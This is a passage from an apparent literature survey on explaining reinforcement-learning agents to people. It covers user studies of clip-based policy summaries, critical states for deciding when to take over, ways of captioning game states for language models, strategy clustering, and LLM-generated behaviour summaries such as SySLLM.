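Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing clips, again with Frogger. Their best agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second agent could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2.0. They gave a third agent a very large penalty for drowning, and it never entered the river, so it never got past level 1.

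The researchers kept the answers of 77 of the 82 participants, who believed they were watching human players. Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds of summary and judged, among other things, whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve. The researchers compared these ratings with the levels the agents had reached and the lives they had lost. The table shows how much the participants misjudged the three agents' relative ability, from 0 for no error to 1 for the largest possible error.

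| Clips in the summary | Level reached | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable moments only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favourable, half unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long clip, from a bad moment to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

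Viewers who saw common situations judged accurately how far the agents got but poorly how much help they needed, and rare situations had the reverse effect. Summaries that mixed opposite kinds of clip worked well on both questions. The summary with six kinds of clip did badly, and viewers were less confident after it than after any other. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that it confused people. Half of its clips also showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty, which made the agents look worse than they were. A single long clip did nearly as well as the best mixtures, perhaps because it showed the agent's normal play between a difficulty and a success.

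None of the summaries conveyed the third agent's problem. Viewers thought that it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was that it would not jump onto the logs. Its strategy is very simple to describe: it never enters the river. Anyone told this could predict where the frog will stop, but a clip can show only that the frog stayed out of the river on that occasion.

### Deciding when to take over

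Huang and colleagues wanted to use critical states to help a person who supervises an agent, such as a self-driving car, and can take control from it. Beforehand, the person sees the states that are critical by the agent's own measure and what the agent does in them. If a dangerous situation then comes up and the person has seen the agent handle one like it, the person doesn't need to step in. If none of the critical states were like it, the person should take over at once. The second rule is hard to follow, because the person has to notice that no similar situation was shown.

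Their first study used Pong and 72 people in six groups. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states, which the researchers had put together by hand with at most one error in each. One set was correct, and one lacked the moment when the ball arrives from above. Two included a state that isn't critical, which was more obvious in one set than in the other. Another showed the paddle making a wrong move. The sixth group saw no states and was told only that the agent wins 95% of its games. Everyone then rated their trust in the agent and said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

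Seeing a wrong move lowered trust (p < 0.0001), but missing or spurious critical states did not lower it significantly. People shown a set with these errors took control somewhat more often than people shown the correct set, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). With an average of 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a visible blunder influenced people much more than an omission, even though an omission can be just as dangerous. Even among people shown the correct set, almost half took control in a critical situation after watching the agent act correctly in a similar one.

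The second study showed 60 people two trained driving agents. One agent crashed every 700 steps on average. The other crashed every 640 steps and also failed in a few simple traffic situations. A third of the people saw ten critical states for each agent, a third saw ten random states, and a third watched each agent drive for a minute. Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse driver (p = 0.001). They also rated the better driver as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant.

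This is good evidence that critical states help people tell a better agent from a worse one, even when the agents' crash rates are close. It is weaker evidence that people learned when to intervene. The significant result combines seven traffic situations, so it doesn't show that people took over in the situations the worse driver couldn't handle. People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the others to take control from either driver.

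### Naming what the agent wants and what it attends to

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, came closer to asking people for a strategy. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent on the usual reward, one on a reward for power pills alone, and one with an extra penalty for dying. The 134 participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy in their own words, and chose up to three of six objects as the most important to the agent. They also chose the better agent in each pair they compared.

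The summaries contained either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps laid over them. The researchers measured a state's importance by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values, rather than between its best and lowest. The lowest Q-value was not very informative because this version of the game has nine joystick actions, several of which often do the same thing, and the agents had rarely tried some of them.

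| Summary | Correct choices of the better agent | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made more difference than the maps did. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming objects than people who saw random clips, both with and without maps. They were significantly better at choosing the better agent only when there were no maps. The maps had no significant effects, although two came close. Maps helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (p = 0.062), and raised the score for written descriptions of the strategy from 1.50 to 2.13 among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088).

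People seem to learn different things from clips and maps. In a later summary of the work, Huber and colleagues wrote that clips were more useful for identifying goals, such as power pills, and maps for identifying what the agent attends to. People with maps more often wrote that the agent relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man. However, fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned the maps, and some people in the pilot studies misread them. They took widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent that considers more information, when the agent hadn't yet learned what was relevant.

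The scoring is also limited because two of the researchers who had trained the agents decided in advance which answers were right. That is reasonable for agents that behave as intended, but the people who trained the CoinRun agent might well have wrongly listed the coin as a right answer.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with bar charts of expected reward. They trained agents that keep a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving in the right-hand lane, and choose the action with the highest total:

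Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here *c* runs over the kinds of reward. Each bar shows how much of one kind of reward the agent expects from an action. After screening, 127 people judged highway-driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. They had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

The bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips worked better than randomly sampled clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference in the highway game. The researchers think the highway game may give agents too few ways to behave differently. Exact replications of these experiments are hard to find, and the highway result is the closest to a failed replication.

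Clips alone were of little use when an agent's preferences were similar in strength. One highway agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 18% of people ranked the two correctly from random clips and 26% from HIGHLIGHTS clips, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. With bars, 44% ranked them correctly from random states and 55% from states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, no more than 31% of any group answered correctly.

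Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, because they show something close to the answer. In Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. There is good reason to think the bars are faithful, because these agents choose their actions by adding up those numbers. But the bars can only show rewards that the designers defined. CoinRun has only one reward, so its chart would have a single bar, for the coin.

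In a second experiment by Amitai and Amir, 45 people judged which of two highway agents showed more of a given trait. For one of the two pairs of agents, people did significantly better with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, mostly because of a coincidence. One agent was rewarded for keeping its distance from other cars, but all five HIGHLIGHTS clips of it happened to show it in the bottom lane, which the other agent's reward favoured. With so few clips, people could easily mistake this for a preference for that lane.

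### Predicting what the agent will do somewhere new

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, directly tested whether people could predict an agent's behavior. They trained the agent in a small world of four connected rooms. During training it always started in the same room, and it learned to reach its goal from there, but it usually failed when it started in another room. People first watched ten clips that began in the usual room. They then saw the agent in an unfamiliar room, followed by three videos of what might happen next, only one of which showed this agent.

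Each group had ten people, and each person answered ten questions. Those who had seen critical states picked the right video 14.6% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had seen random clips. Guessing would have given 33.3%. One of the wrong videos came from an agent that always succeeds in the new room, which is presumably what people expected to see after ten clips of competent play. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

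None of the recordings included the unfamiliar room, so selecting better clips from them would not have solved this. The study's method creates new situations. It pauses the agent at a random moment, has a second program steer it to a part of the world that it doesn't normally visit, and then lets it continue by itself. People who watched these clips were right 36.4% of the time, which was significantly better than the other two groups but hardly better than guessing, even though they had seen the agent in the unfamiliar room.

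In a second task, people only had to predict whether the agent would succeed. Accuracy was 63% with random clips, 64% with critical states and 69% with the new situations, but the differences were not significant. Every group saw clips of some kind, so it is unclear how accurate people would have been without them.

The study was small, its participants were not experts, and it identified critical states by low entropy, the less reliable of the two measures that Huang and colleagues proposed. But it reproduces the situation in CoinRun quite closely, because nothing in the recordings shows how the agent behaves elsewhere.

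People may predict an agent's actions better from states chosen to make its policy easy to reconstruct. Huber and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one by Lage and colleagues, in which people made predictions from such examples and did better when the method of choosing them suited the way they reasoned. This suggests that the best states for learning a policy need not be the ones where the most reward is at stake. In *ReShap* (2026), one of the newest studies, participants work out the next action from a readable version of the policy and watch clips only to rate how much they trust the agent.

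### Showing instead of telling

A clip has an advantage over a written description because it shows what the agent did, such as jumping over an enemy. A caption or written summary may credit the agent with a goal it doesn't have, or repeat general knowledge about the game. Clips also don't require anyone to decide beforehand which concepts are relevant. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that explanations built from sentence templates need a lot of knowledge about the task, while their clips use data that ordinary training already produces and are easier for non-experts to follow. Amir and Amir compare their video summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. People are used to assessing skill this way, and the experiments on choosing between agents suggest they can assess programs this way too.

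The selection can still mislead, as the clips in the bottom lane did, though in principle a better selection can fix that. It is harder to address the objection that viewers interpret what they see and describe it in their own words. The Frogger expert did leap between logs, but it was the viewer who called this "indecisive". One of Amir and Amir's participants explained a choice by saying of the agent, "He went the way I would have." This participant was judging the agent by a human strategy that it may not have had. Sequeira and Gervasio state that their summaries are not explanations, and they warn that people may extrapolate beyond what they have seen.

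Part of the problem is that viewers start with different beliefs about the agent. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, 2025) criticises the usual measures of importance for ignoring this. A clip that corrects a viewer's false belief is more useful to them than one that confirms what they expected, however much reward is at stake in each. Someone who assumes that the CoinRun agent has learned to pursue the coin will see each successful jump as further confirmation.

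People's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether their interpretation is right. In the first Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out. In the Frogger study by Amitai and Amir, disagreement clips greatly improved people's choices without significantly changing their confidence or satisfaction.

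One remedy is to let viewers check their interpretations. In *ASQ-IT* (2025), Amitai, Amir and Avni describe a system that lets people search a library of clips by choosing conditions from menus. A person who notices that the frog sometimes steps backwards for no apparent reason can ask for every clip in which it does so while the road ahead is clear. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed summary. An earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), suggests why. Of the people using HIGHLIGHTS (apparently five), four said they had difficulty confirming or refuting their hypotheses, and three lost confidence because they couldn't see the videos they needed. Like selecting clips, though, searching can show only recorded play.

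As another remedy, Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short description of what each clip is meant to convey. This gives up some of the advantage of showing, since the description may be wrong. But other people can test a written claim, while a viewer's unstated interpretation may never be tested. *From Actions to Words* (2025) goes further and compares HIGHLIGHTS clips with text-only summaries.

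## Putting game states and sequences of moves into words

An agent's recorded games consist of numbers or images. To describe its strategy in text, researchers have to caption individual states and then divide long sequences of states into stages or strategies they can name. If either step omits a relevant fact, the writer of the final description can only guess at it.

### Ways to render a state

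The most direct method is a captioner, a hand-written program that turns the game's variables into sentences. If the player is in column 12 and the coin in column 40, it might write "The coin is 28 columns to the player's right." *From Actions to Words* assumes that such a program is available. A captioner can also copy the state with almost no interpretation. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. This captioner copies the game's map of symbols and the turn number into text and adds no hints about how to plan.

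Other systems describe a state with predicates, statements such as "the ball is close" that are either true or false. Predicates are easy to combine into rules, but someone has to define them, and programmers usually do this by hand for each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the meaning of "left of" varies between Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player counts as left of a ladder only when standing on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any height, and in Skiing, "left of" is measured from the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL learns these definitions during play, starting from a language model's generic version. The agent may earn less reward if training keeps a predicate too close to the generic version, but the predicate may no longer match its name if training changes it too much.

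*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that chess has exact notations, with FEN recording a single position and PGN a whole game, while prose can convey plans but is ambiguous and leaves things out. FEN does not record how a game reached a position, so it cannot show whether a move would let the opponent claim a draw by repetition, which depends on earlier positions.

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read the screen directly, so nobody has to write a captioner. But it may misread the screen. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models counted the rows and columns of chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards correctly only 2.26% of the time. *SEAM* (2025) traces some errors to the way models cut an image into patches. When a cut fell near where two lines of a diagram met, models described things that weren't there.

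### Two states with the same caption

Suppose a captioner for Pong uses two predicates, "the ball is close" and "the ball is level with the paddle". In one state the ball is close, level with the paddle and rising steeply, so the agent moves up. In another the ball is in the same place but falling, so the agent moves down. Both states get the caption "The ball is close and level with the paddle."

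If a recording contains 50 states of each kind, the captions show an agent that moves up half the time and down half the time in the same situation. A summary of these captions could reasonably call the agent indecisive, even though it returns every ball. The captions omit the ball's direction, so a better writer or a larger language model would not help.

There is a simple upper limit on how well anyone could predict the agent's actions from captions alone:

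best possible accuracy = Σ_c P(c) · maxₐ P(a | c)

Here *c* runs over the captions, P(c) is the share of states with that caption, and P(a | c) is how often the agent takes action *a* in those states. The best guess for each caption is the agent's most common action. In the example, this gives 50% accuracy. Adding "rising" or "falling" to the caption raises the accuracy to 100%.

The order of the captions can sometimes reveal movement that the captions themselves omit. If the ball was below the paddle in the previous caption, it must be rising. But a summary made from isolated critical states has no earlier captions, so a captioner for critical states needs to describe movement explicitly.

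### Captions that include too much

A captioner that reads the game's variables may have information the agent lacks. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) uses a game called Door-Key, in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it, with everything behind a wall blacked out. A captioner with access to the full map could write "The agent walks away from the key" when the key is behind a wall. A reader would conclude that the agent isn't trying to get the key, when the agent may never have seen it.

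Building captions from the agent's observation prevents this error. If the agent has memory, it may have seen the key earlier, so the captioner would also need to track what the agent has already observed.

Things that the agent can see but doesn't use are harder to deal with. For a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, the caption "The ball is approaching the paddle" is true but suggests the wrong reason for the agent's move. Leaving out the ball wouldn't solve this, since nobody knows in advance which objects a given agent relies on. A captioner can at least mention the opponent's paddle as well. If its captions mention only the ball and the agent's own paddle, every explanation based on them will have to be about the ball.

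### The same states in different forms

Even when two renderings contain the same information, a language model may use one much better than the other. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) gave Llama 3 models a 5 × 5 grid with a player and a goal and asked for one move at a time. The grid came in six equivalent forms: two with coordinates, two that laid out the grid in symbols or words, and two in prose. Each model had 100 trials with each form. The smallest models mostly performed about as well as random moves. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal more than twice as often with coordinates in JSON as with any form that lacked coordinates. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of trials with JSON, and the two largest models succeeded in more than 74% of trials with every form.

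Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, found a similar gap with mazes presented either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. They counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched the stored solution, so some of the failures may have been valid routes. The wording of the request also made a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed almost all the 5 × 5 mazes in list form until the researchers told it to reason step by step, and then it solved 78%.

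*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Craftax, a much larger game of exploration and survival. All three models compared did better with a grid of symbols and a legend than with either images or the game's own text.

| Task and model | Coordinates or list | Grid of symbols | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal, Llama 3.1 8B (success) | 66% | 30% | – |
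| 5 × 5 maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash (success) | 86% | 34% | – |
| 7 × 7 maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash (success) | 80% | 16% | – |
| Craftax, GPT-5.6 Sol (share of maximum reward) | 0.3% | 11.4% | 3.7% |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that with the grid, a model doesn't have to rebuild a map from coordinates or recognise objects by sight. The results may differ because of the number of objects. Two pairs of coordinates fully describe Martorell's grid, while a view in Craftax contains many objects whose relative positions matter. The Craftax averages come from only five games each, but the gap is large.

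The best form depends on the task. According to *VisGym* (2026), GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with text as with images, but every model did better with images on matchstick puzzles, probably because text characters distorted the shapes.

All four studies measure how well a model acts, but a model can fail because it misread the state or because it read the state correctly and planned badly. Martorell recovered information about the player's and the goal's positions from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity with all six forms, which suggests that misreading wasn't the whole problem. When a language model describes an agent, misreading is the main concern because the model only has to report what the agent did. Researchers could check for misreading by asking the model questions with known answers, such as which objects are to the player's left, before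 asking for a summary.

### The places an agent heads for

Captioning every state in a recording produces thousands of captions. Luss and colleagues reduce the number by looking for strategic states, which serve as intermediate goals. Their method, SSX, works from the agent's movements instead of its Q-values:

1. Work out how likely the agent is to go from each state to each other state in one step. Treat the negative logarithm of that probability as a distance, so that the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one.
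2. Group states that are close together by this measure.
3. For each state in a group, count the most likely paths from the group to the outside that pass through it.
4. Choose the states with the highest counts, with a penalty for choosing states too close together.

The count in the third step is

C(s, Φ) = Σ_{s′ ∈ Φ, s′ ≠ s} Σ_{s″ ∉ Φ} 1[s lies on the most likely path from s′ to s″]

where Φ is the group and 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Suppose a room has 25 cells, there are 70 cells outside it, and every path out goes through one doorway that belongs to the room. The doorway's count is 24 × 70 = 1,680. A corner cell that no path crosses has a count of zero. The grouping in the second step uses the count too, so that a doorway tends to join the room whose paths run through it.

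In Four Rooms, an agent crosses an 11 × 11 grid divided by walls to reach a goal in the top right-hand room. SSX received no map of the rooms, yet its four groups of cells matched them almost perfectly, and the strategic states it picked were the doorways. In each of the two rooms next to the goal room, it ranked the doorway into the goal room highest. A person can quite easily turn this into the sentence "The agent goes to the door that leads towards the goal." Grouping the cells by the agent's action instead scatters each group across the grid, which makes it hard to say what its cells have in common.

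Strategic states can differ from critical states. Luss and colleagues trained a small Pac-Man agent to eat ordinary food, with a penalty for eating the power pill. The gap between the best and worst Q-values was large when Pac-Man stood next to the pill, because one wrong step would lose points. That makes the state critical, but the agent isn't trying to reach it. Someone who treated critical states as destinations would wrongly conclude that the agent tries to get near the pill.

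For larger games, SSX uses only the states within a few moves of a starting point, six in Door-Key and eight in the Pac-Man game. The strategic states it finds are therefore short-term goals. In one Door-Key example, the strategic state shows the agent facing the door from some way off, and a person might wonder why it isn't closer. Luss and colleagues answer that a strategic state explains the policy, not human intuition. The six-move limit could also explain the distance. The results were fairly stable when the researchers removed three pieces of food from a starting board, with Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifting by 0.63 cells on average.

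Luss and colleagues tested SSX by asking people whether an explanation came from a Pac-Man agent that eats food or one that hunts ghosts. Each person answered ten questions with SSX and ten with a picture version of VIPER, a method that summarises a policy as a decision tree. The researchers kept 32 of 37 responses after removing likely duplicates. Participants were right significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% for VIPER.

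So strategic states can help people recognise which of two known goals an agent has. The study didn't test whether people could discover a goal that the researchers had not listed, and it didn't compare SSX with clips of critical states. The researchers also chose the number of groups with human understanding in mind. Four groups fit the four rooms neatly, but three or six groups could not have matched them as well. If people pick the number that makes the most sense to them, the groups may reflect their idea of the game more than the agent's behaviour.

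### Sorting whole games into strategies

An agent may play differently from one game to the next. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) sort recorded games into groups and then look for a description of each group. They use a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the player has to destroy an enemy command centre. If the player first captures a building called a Starport, they get aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down.

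The researchers recorded 1,000 games each from a hand-written script, a trained agent and a player that acted at random. A program converted every moment of each game into 51 features, such as whether the enemy was close, whether the player's force was worth more than the enemy's, and whether ground units were advancing. It then turned each game into a list of several thousand numbers that record how often each condition held and how closely certain actions followed one another. A clustering algorithm grouped games with similar lists. By a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, four was the best number of groups for both the script's games and the trained agent's.

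To describe a group, the method fills in two templates:

- At some point, condition C holds, and the player then does A for at least a given share of the next *d* steps.
- The player does A for at least a given share of the time until G becomes true.

Many statements of this kind will be true of a group by accident. The method therefore compares *p*, the share of the group's games in which a statement is true, with *q*, its share in the random player's games. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, the score is

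p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one group of the script's games, 72% had no Starport at some point, but so did 54% of the random player's games, so this statement scores only 0.07. In another group, ground units attacked the command centre until it fell in 71% of games, compared with about 1% of the random player's games, so this statement scores 3.06.

Sequeira and colleagues compared the descriptions with the script's actual rules, rather than testing them on people, and found a good match. For example, the script attacks with aircraft alone whenever it has any, and the method found that the aircraft attacked the command centre while the ground units stayed still. But the researchers had chosen which features to include partly based on the script's rules. The result therefore shows that the method can find a strategy when the vocabulary suits it, but not how well it would work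 on an unknown strategy.

The trained agent was harder to describe. It destroyed the command centre in only 13% of games, compared with 52% for the script. In a group of 158 games, it captured the Starport and then attacked with aircraft. In a group of 205, it lost all its units while trying to capture a secondary building. The largest group had 535 games, in which its units mostly wandered and avoided the enemy. The researchers drew no conclusions from the last group, which had two games.

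Clustering doesn't distinguish a strategy from a result, such as losing all one's units. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) reports the same problem in a simpler strategy game, with clustering that used no hand-made features. One cluster contained games that different programs lost to a quick attack before they could play as they normally do. Another mixed some games by one of the strongest programs with games by random players.

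Comparing the agent with a random player also fails to remove patterns that any competent player would show, although it removes those that arise by chance. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the statement "The agent moves right until it gets the coin" would be true in nearly all the trained agent's games and few of a random player's. It would therefore score very well, even though the agent is not pursuing the coin. Comparing the agent with another competent agent that has a different goal would be more informative.

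Sequeira and colleagues also note that sorting whole games may not separate the strategies within them. They propose dividing games at decision points where the choice significantly affects the outcome, so that the different paths between those points would be the strategies. Descriptions would then be divided at critical states. However, a random player might never reach the same points, so the method would need a baseline other than random play.

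### Where partners commit to a strategy

Two cooperating players may have several equally good strategies and fail only because they choose different ones. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied a maze with two jewels behind two doors. A door opens only while one player stands on its button, so the players must agree on who fetches which jewel and in what order.

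Their policy takes a strategy *z* as an extra input, and can therefore give different action probabilities in the same state. Clustering recorded play yields *k* typical strategies. A state is strategy-critical if

(1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D_KL(π(·|s, zᵢ) ‖ π(·|s, zⱼ)) > t

π(·|s, zᵢ) stands for the action probabilities in state *s* under strategy *i*, and *t* is a threshold. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

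D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

The divergence between two strategies' action probabilities is zero when the probabilities are identical. Suppose that at a junction one strategy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 in each direction, and the average over all four pairings, including each strategy with itself, is 0.88. In a corridor where both strategies go forward with probability 0.98, the average is zero.

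The entropy rule of Huang and colleagues would select the corridor, because the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action there. The new measure selects the junction instead. Because it doesn't use reward, it can also find a choice between two equally good routes, which measures based on Q-values miss. However, it needs a policy that takes a strategy as input, and most game-playing agents don't have one.

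Pandya and colleagues found that most strategy-critical states came just before the players committed to a strategy. They used these states to choose the opening image of each explanation. The other images show landmarks, which are states that every recorded game in a strategy's cluster passes through. A person wrote out the rules and the positions in each landmark, and ChatGPT described in under 15 words what happened between each landmark and the next. In the published example, ChatGPT wrote that one player moves to a button and the other collects a jewel. It didn't mention the reason for the manoeuvre, which is that the door would have stayed shut without the player on the button.

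The researchers recruited 49 people to play with a simulated robot partner and analysed data from 43. Some saw landmark images with text, some saw a video that paused at each landmark to show the text, some saw a plain video, and some received no explanation.

- In the maze, people who saw landmarks in either form finished their first game significantly faster than people with no explanation. Those who saw the plain video did not.
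- People followed the robot's suggested strategy significantly more often with landmark images than with the plain video.
- In a simpler task, where the players only had to avoid bumping into each other, all three kinds of explanation led to faster first games than no explanation, including the plain video.
- When a new partner later used a strategy without announcing it, the type of explanation made no significant difference in either task.

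The landmark groups had text and the plain-video group did not, so the text may account for some of the benefit. Each group also had only 7 to 14 people. In the maze, the trained policy had proved unreliable with real people, so the researchers replaced it with a planner that moves from landmark to landmark. The descriptions of that robot could therefore hardly have been wrong. The study shows that naming the stages of a strategy can help a partner coordinate, but not that landmarks accurately describe a trained network.

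### Who chooses the vocabulary

In most of this work, researchers choose the vocabulary before they know the strategy. Sequeira and colleagues, for instance, call two forces "close" when the distance between them is 5% to 10% of the longest distance on the board. An agent that attacks as soon as the distance falls to 7% has a simple strategy, but their features can't express it, because 7% and 9% both count as "close". The best description they allow is that the agent attacks when it is close.

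*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns that a list of concepts will usually be incomplete. A system may then accept a wrong hypothesis that it can state in the concepts it has, instead of recognising that one is missing. If the vocabulary for CoinRun includes the coin, enemies and platforms but not the wall at the end, a description can name only the coin as the agent's destination.

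One response is to let the user choose the words. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) answers questions about an agent's decisions in terms the user specifies. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) starts from a partial list of concepts and lets the user add one by giving examples of states where it does and doesn't apply. A small model then learns to recognise the concept in new states. The paper uses these concepts to tell an agent which states to avoid, but the same procedure could add concepts to a captioner's vocabulary. The user would still have to suspect that a concept matters before adding it.

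Another response is to work from the raw record without choosing a vocabulary first. *JSON-Bag* (2025) describes a method that breaks the text of each game state into small pieces and counts them, for example to identify which agent was playing. In some games this captured information that hand-made features had missed. In Dots and Boxes, however, the number of turns alone identified the agent 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the raw text. The text included the number of turns, but the method treated each number as an unrelated word. Even when raw records work well, a person still has to choose words for the patterns afterwards.

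The formula from the Pong example offers a partial check on a vocabulary. If an agent acts differently in states with the same caption, but always acts the same way when researchers replay any one of those states, the captions lack something the agent responds to. The check doesn't identify what is missing, and it can't detect a missing concept that never varies independently in the recordings. In ordinary CoinRun levels, for instance, captions that mention only the coin would predict the agent's moves just as well as captions that also mention the wall.

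## Summaries written by language models and judged by readers

SySLLM, which Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir introduced in 2025, uses a captioner to turn recorded games into text. A language model then reads the text and describes what the games have in common, and it can cover far more games than a person would watch. The latest version of the work, *From Actions to Words*, came out in May 2026 with a new title and five authors. It covers nine agents and two studies of how readers judged the summaries, one with experts and one with members of the public.

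### The case for text

A viewer who sees an agent turn towards a key in one clip and open a door in another has to work out that the agent fetches the key before it looks for the door. Viewers can also watch only a limited number of clips. Admoni and colleagues argue that text can make these connections for the viewer, because a sentence can describe a habit that appears across many games. Their method needs only recordings of play, while HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's Q-values.

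They write the ideal summary as

T* = argmax_T U(T | B)

where B is the set of recordings, T is a possible summary, and U is higher for summaries that cover recurring behaviour, stay short and agree with the recordings. SySLLM never calculates U. The researchers use the formula as a guide to the design, and they check agreement with the agent's behaviour afterwards by asking people.

### From fifty episodes to one summary

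Seven of the nine agents play in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the world called Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a door with it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes. Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into text, and a program stores these captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
2. The program puts all the records into one prompt. The prompt also states the goal of the task, lists the possible actions, and asks for recurring patterns, performance figures, the randomness of the agent's actions and the extent of its field of vision.
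3. GPT-4 Turbo writes ten candidate summaries, which differ because the model samples its words partly at random.
4. Another model converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program averages the ten embeddings to find their centre.
5. The program ranks the candidates by their distance from the centre and keeps the fifth closest.

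Candidates near the centre tend to make general statements, and those further out contain more specific detail, so the fifth is a compromise. This step compares the candidates with each other, not with the recordings, so a mistake shared by all ten will also be in the final summary. The program keeps one candidate unchanged instead of merging them, so a mistake that appears only in that candidate will remain too.

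SySLLM has no step for selecting critical states. Fifty Unlock episodes of about 20 steps each total roughly 1,000 steps, which fit in one prompt. Episodes of Crafter, the survival game, are much longer. For each of the two Crafter agents, the researchers recorded five episodes, had the model summarise each one separately, and then had it combine the five summaries. In this last stage, they prompted the model to calculate how much the agent's actions varied between episodes, which it could do properly only if the first-stage summaries had kept the action counts.

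### Checking one summary

An earlier version of *From Actions to Words* includes the full summary of an Unlock agent with a wide field of view. In it, GPT-4 Turbo described "a pattern of turning towards the nearest key or door" after the agent had spotted one, and said that successful episodes took about 15 to 25 steps. The second claim fits the agent's results well. Over 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 93% of the time and took 20.25 steps on average. If its failures lasted the full 70 steps, its successes averaged about 16.5.

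Other parts of the summary are less accurate. It refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The number may have come from the 70-step limit in the prompt. The summary gives no success rate, although the prompt had suggested one. It also reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck, although with a 93% success rate one would expect three or four of the 50 episodes to have failed.

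The model also inferred that the agent had a "limited perception range" and needed to move closer to distant objects to detect them. But the researchers describe this agent as seeing every cell in front of it (the latest version of the paper gives its view as 7 × 7 cells), so it would usually need to turn rather than move closer. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it included an instruction to work out the field of vision and a note that the agent might see only part of the grid. The summary of a short-sighted agent, which sees only 3 × 3 cells, contains nearly the same sentence about decisions depending heavily on the immediate field of vision, so a reader with both summaries couldn't tell from that sentence which agent sees less.

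The summary also correctly gives the agent's goal as finding the key and opening the door, but the prompt already stated that the goal was to open the door. To test whether a model can infer a goal from an agent's behaviour, researchers would have to leave the goal out of the prompt.

### What the experts agreed with

Six graduate students who research reinforcement learning judged the summaries of eight agents, with three students for each agent. The study left out the ninth agent, which acted at random in Unlock. For each agent, the students watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own summary, following nearly the same instructions as the language model.

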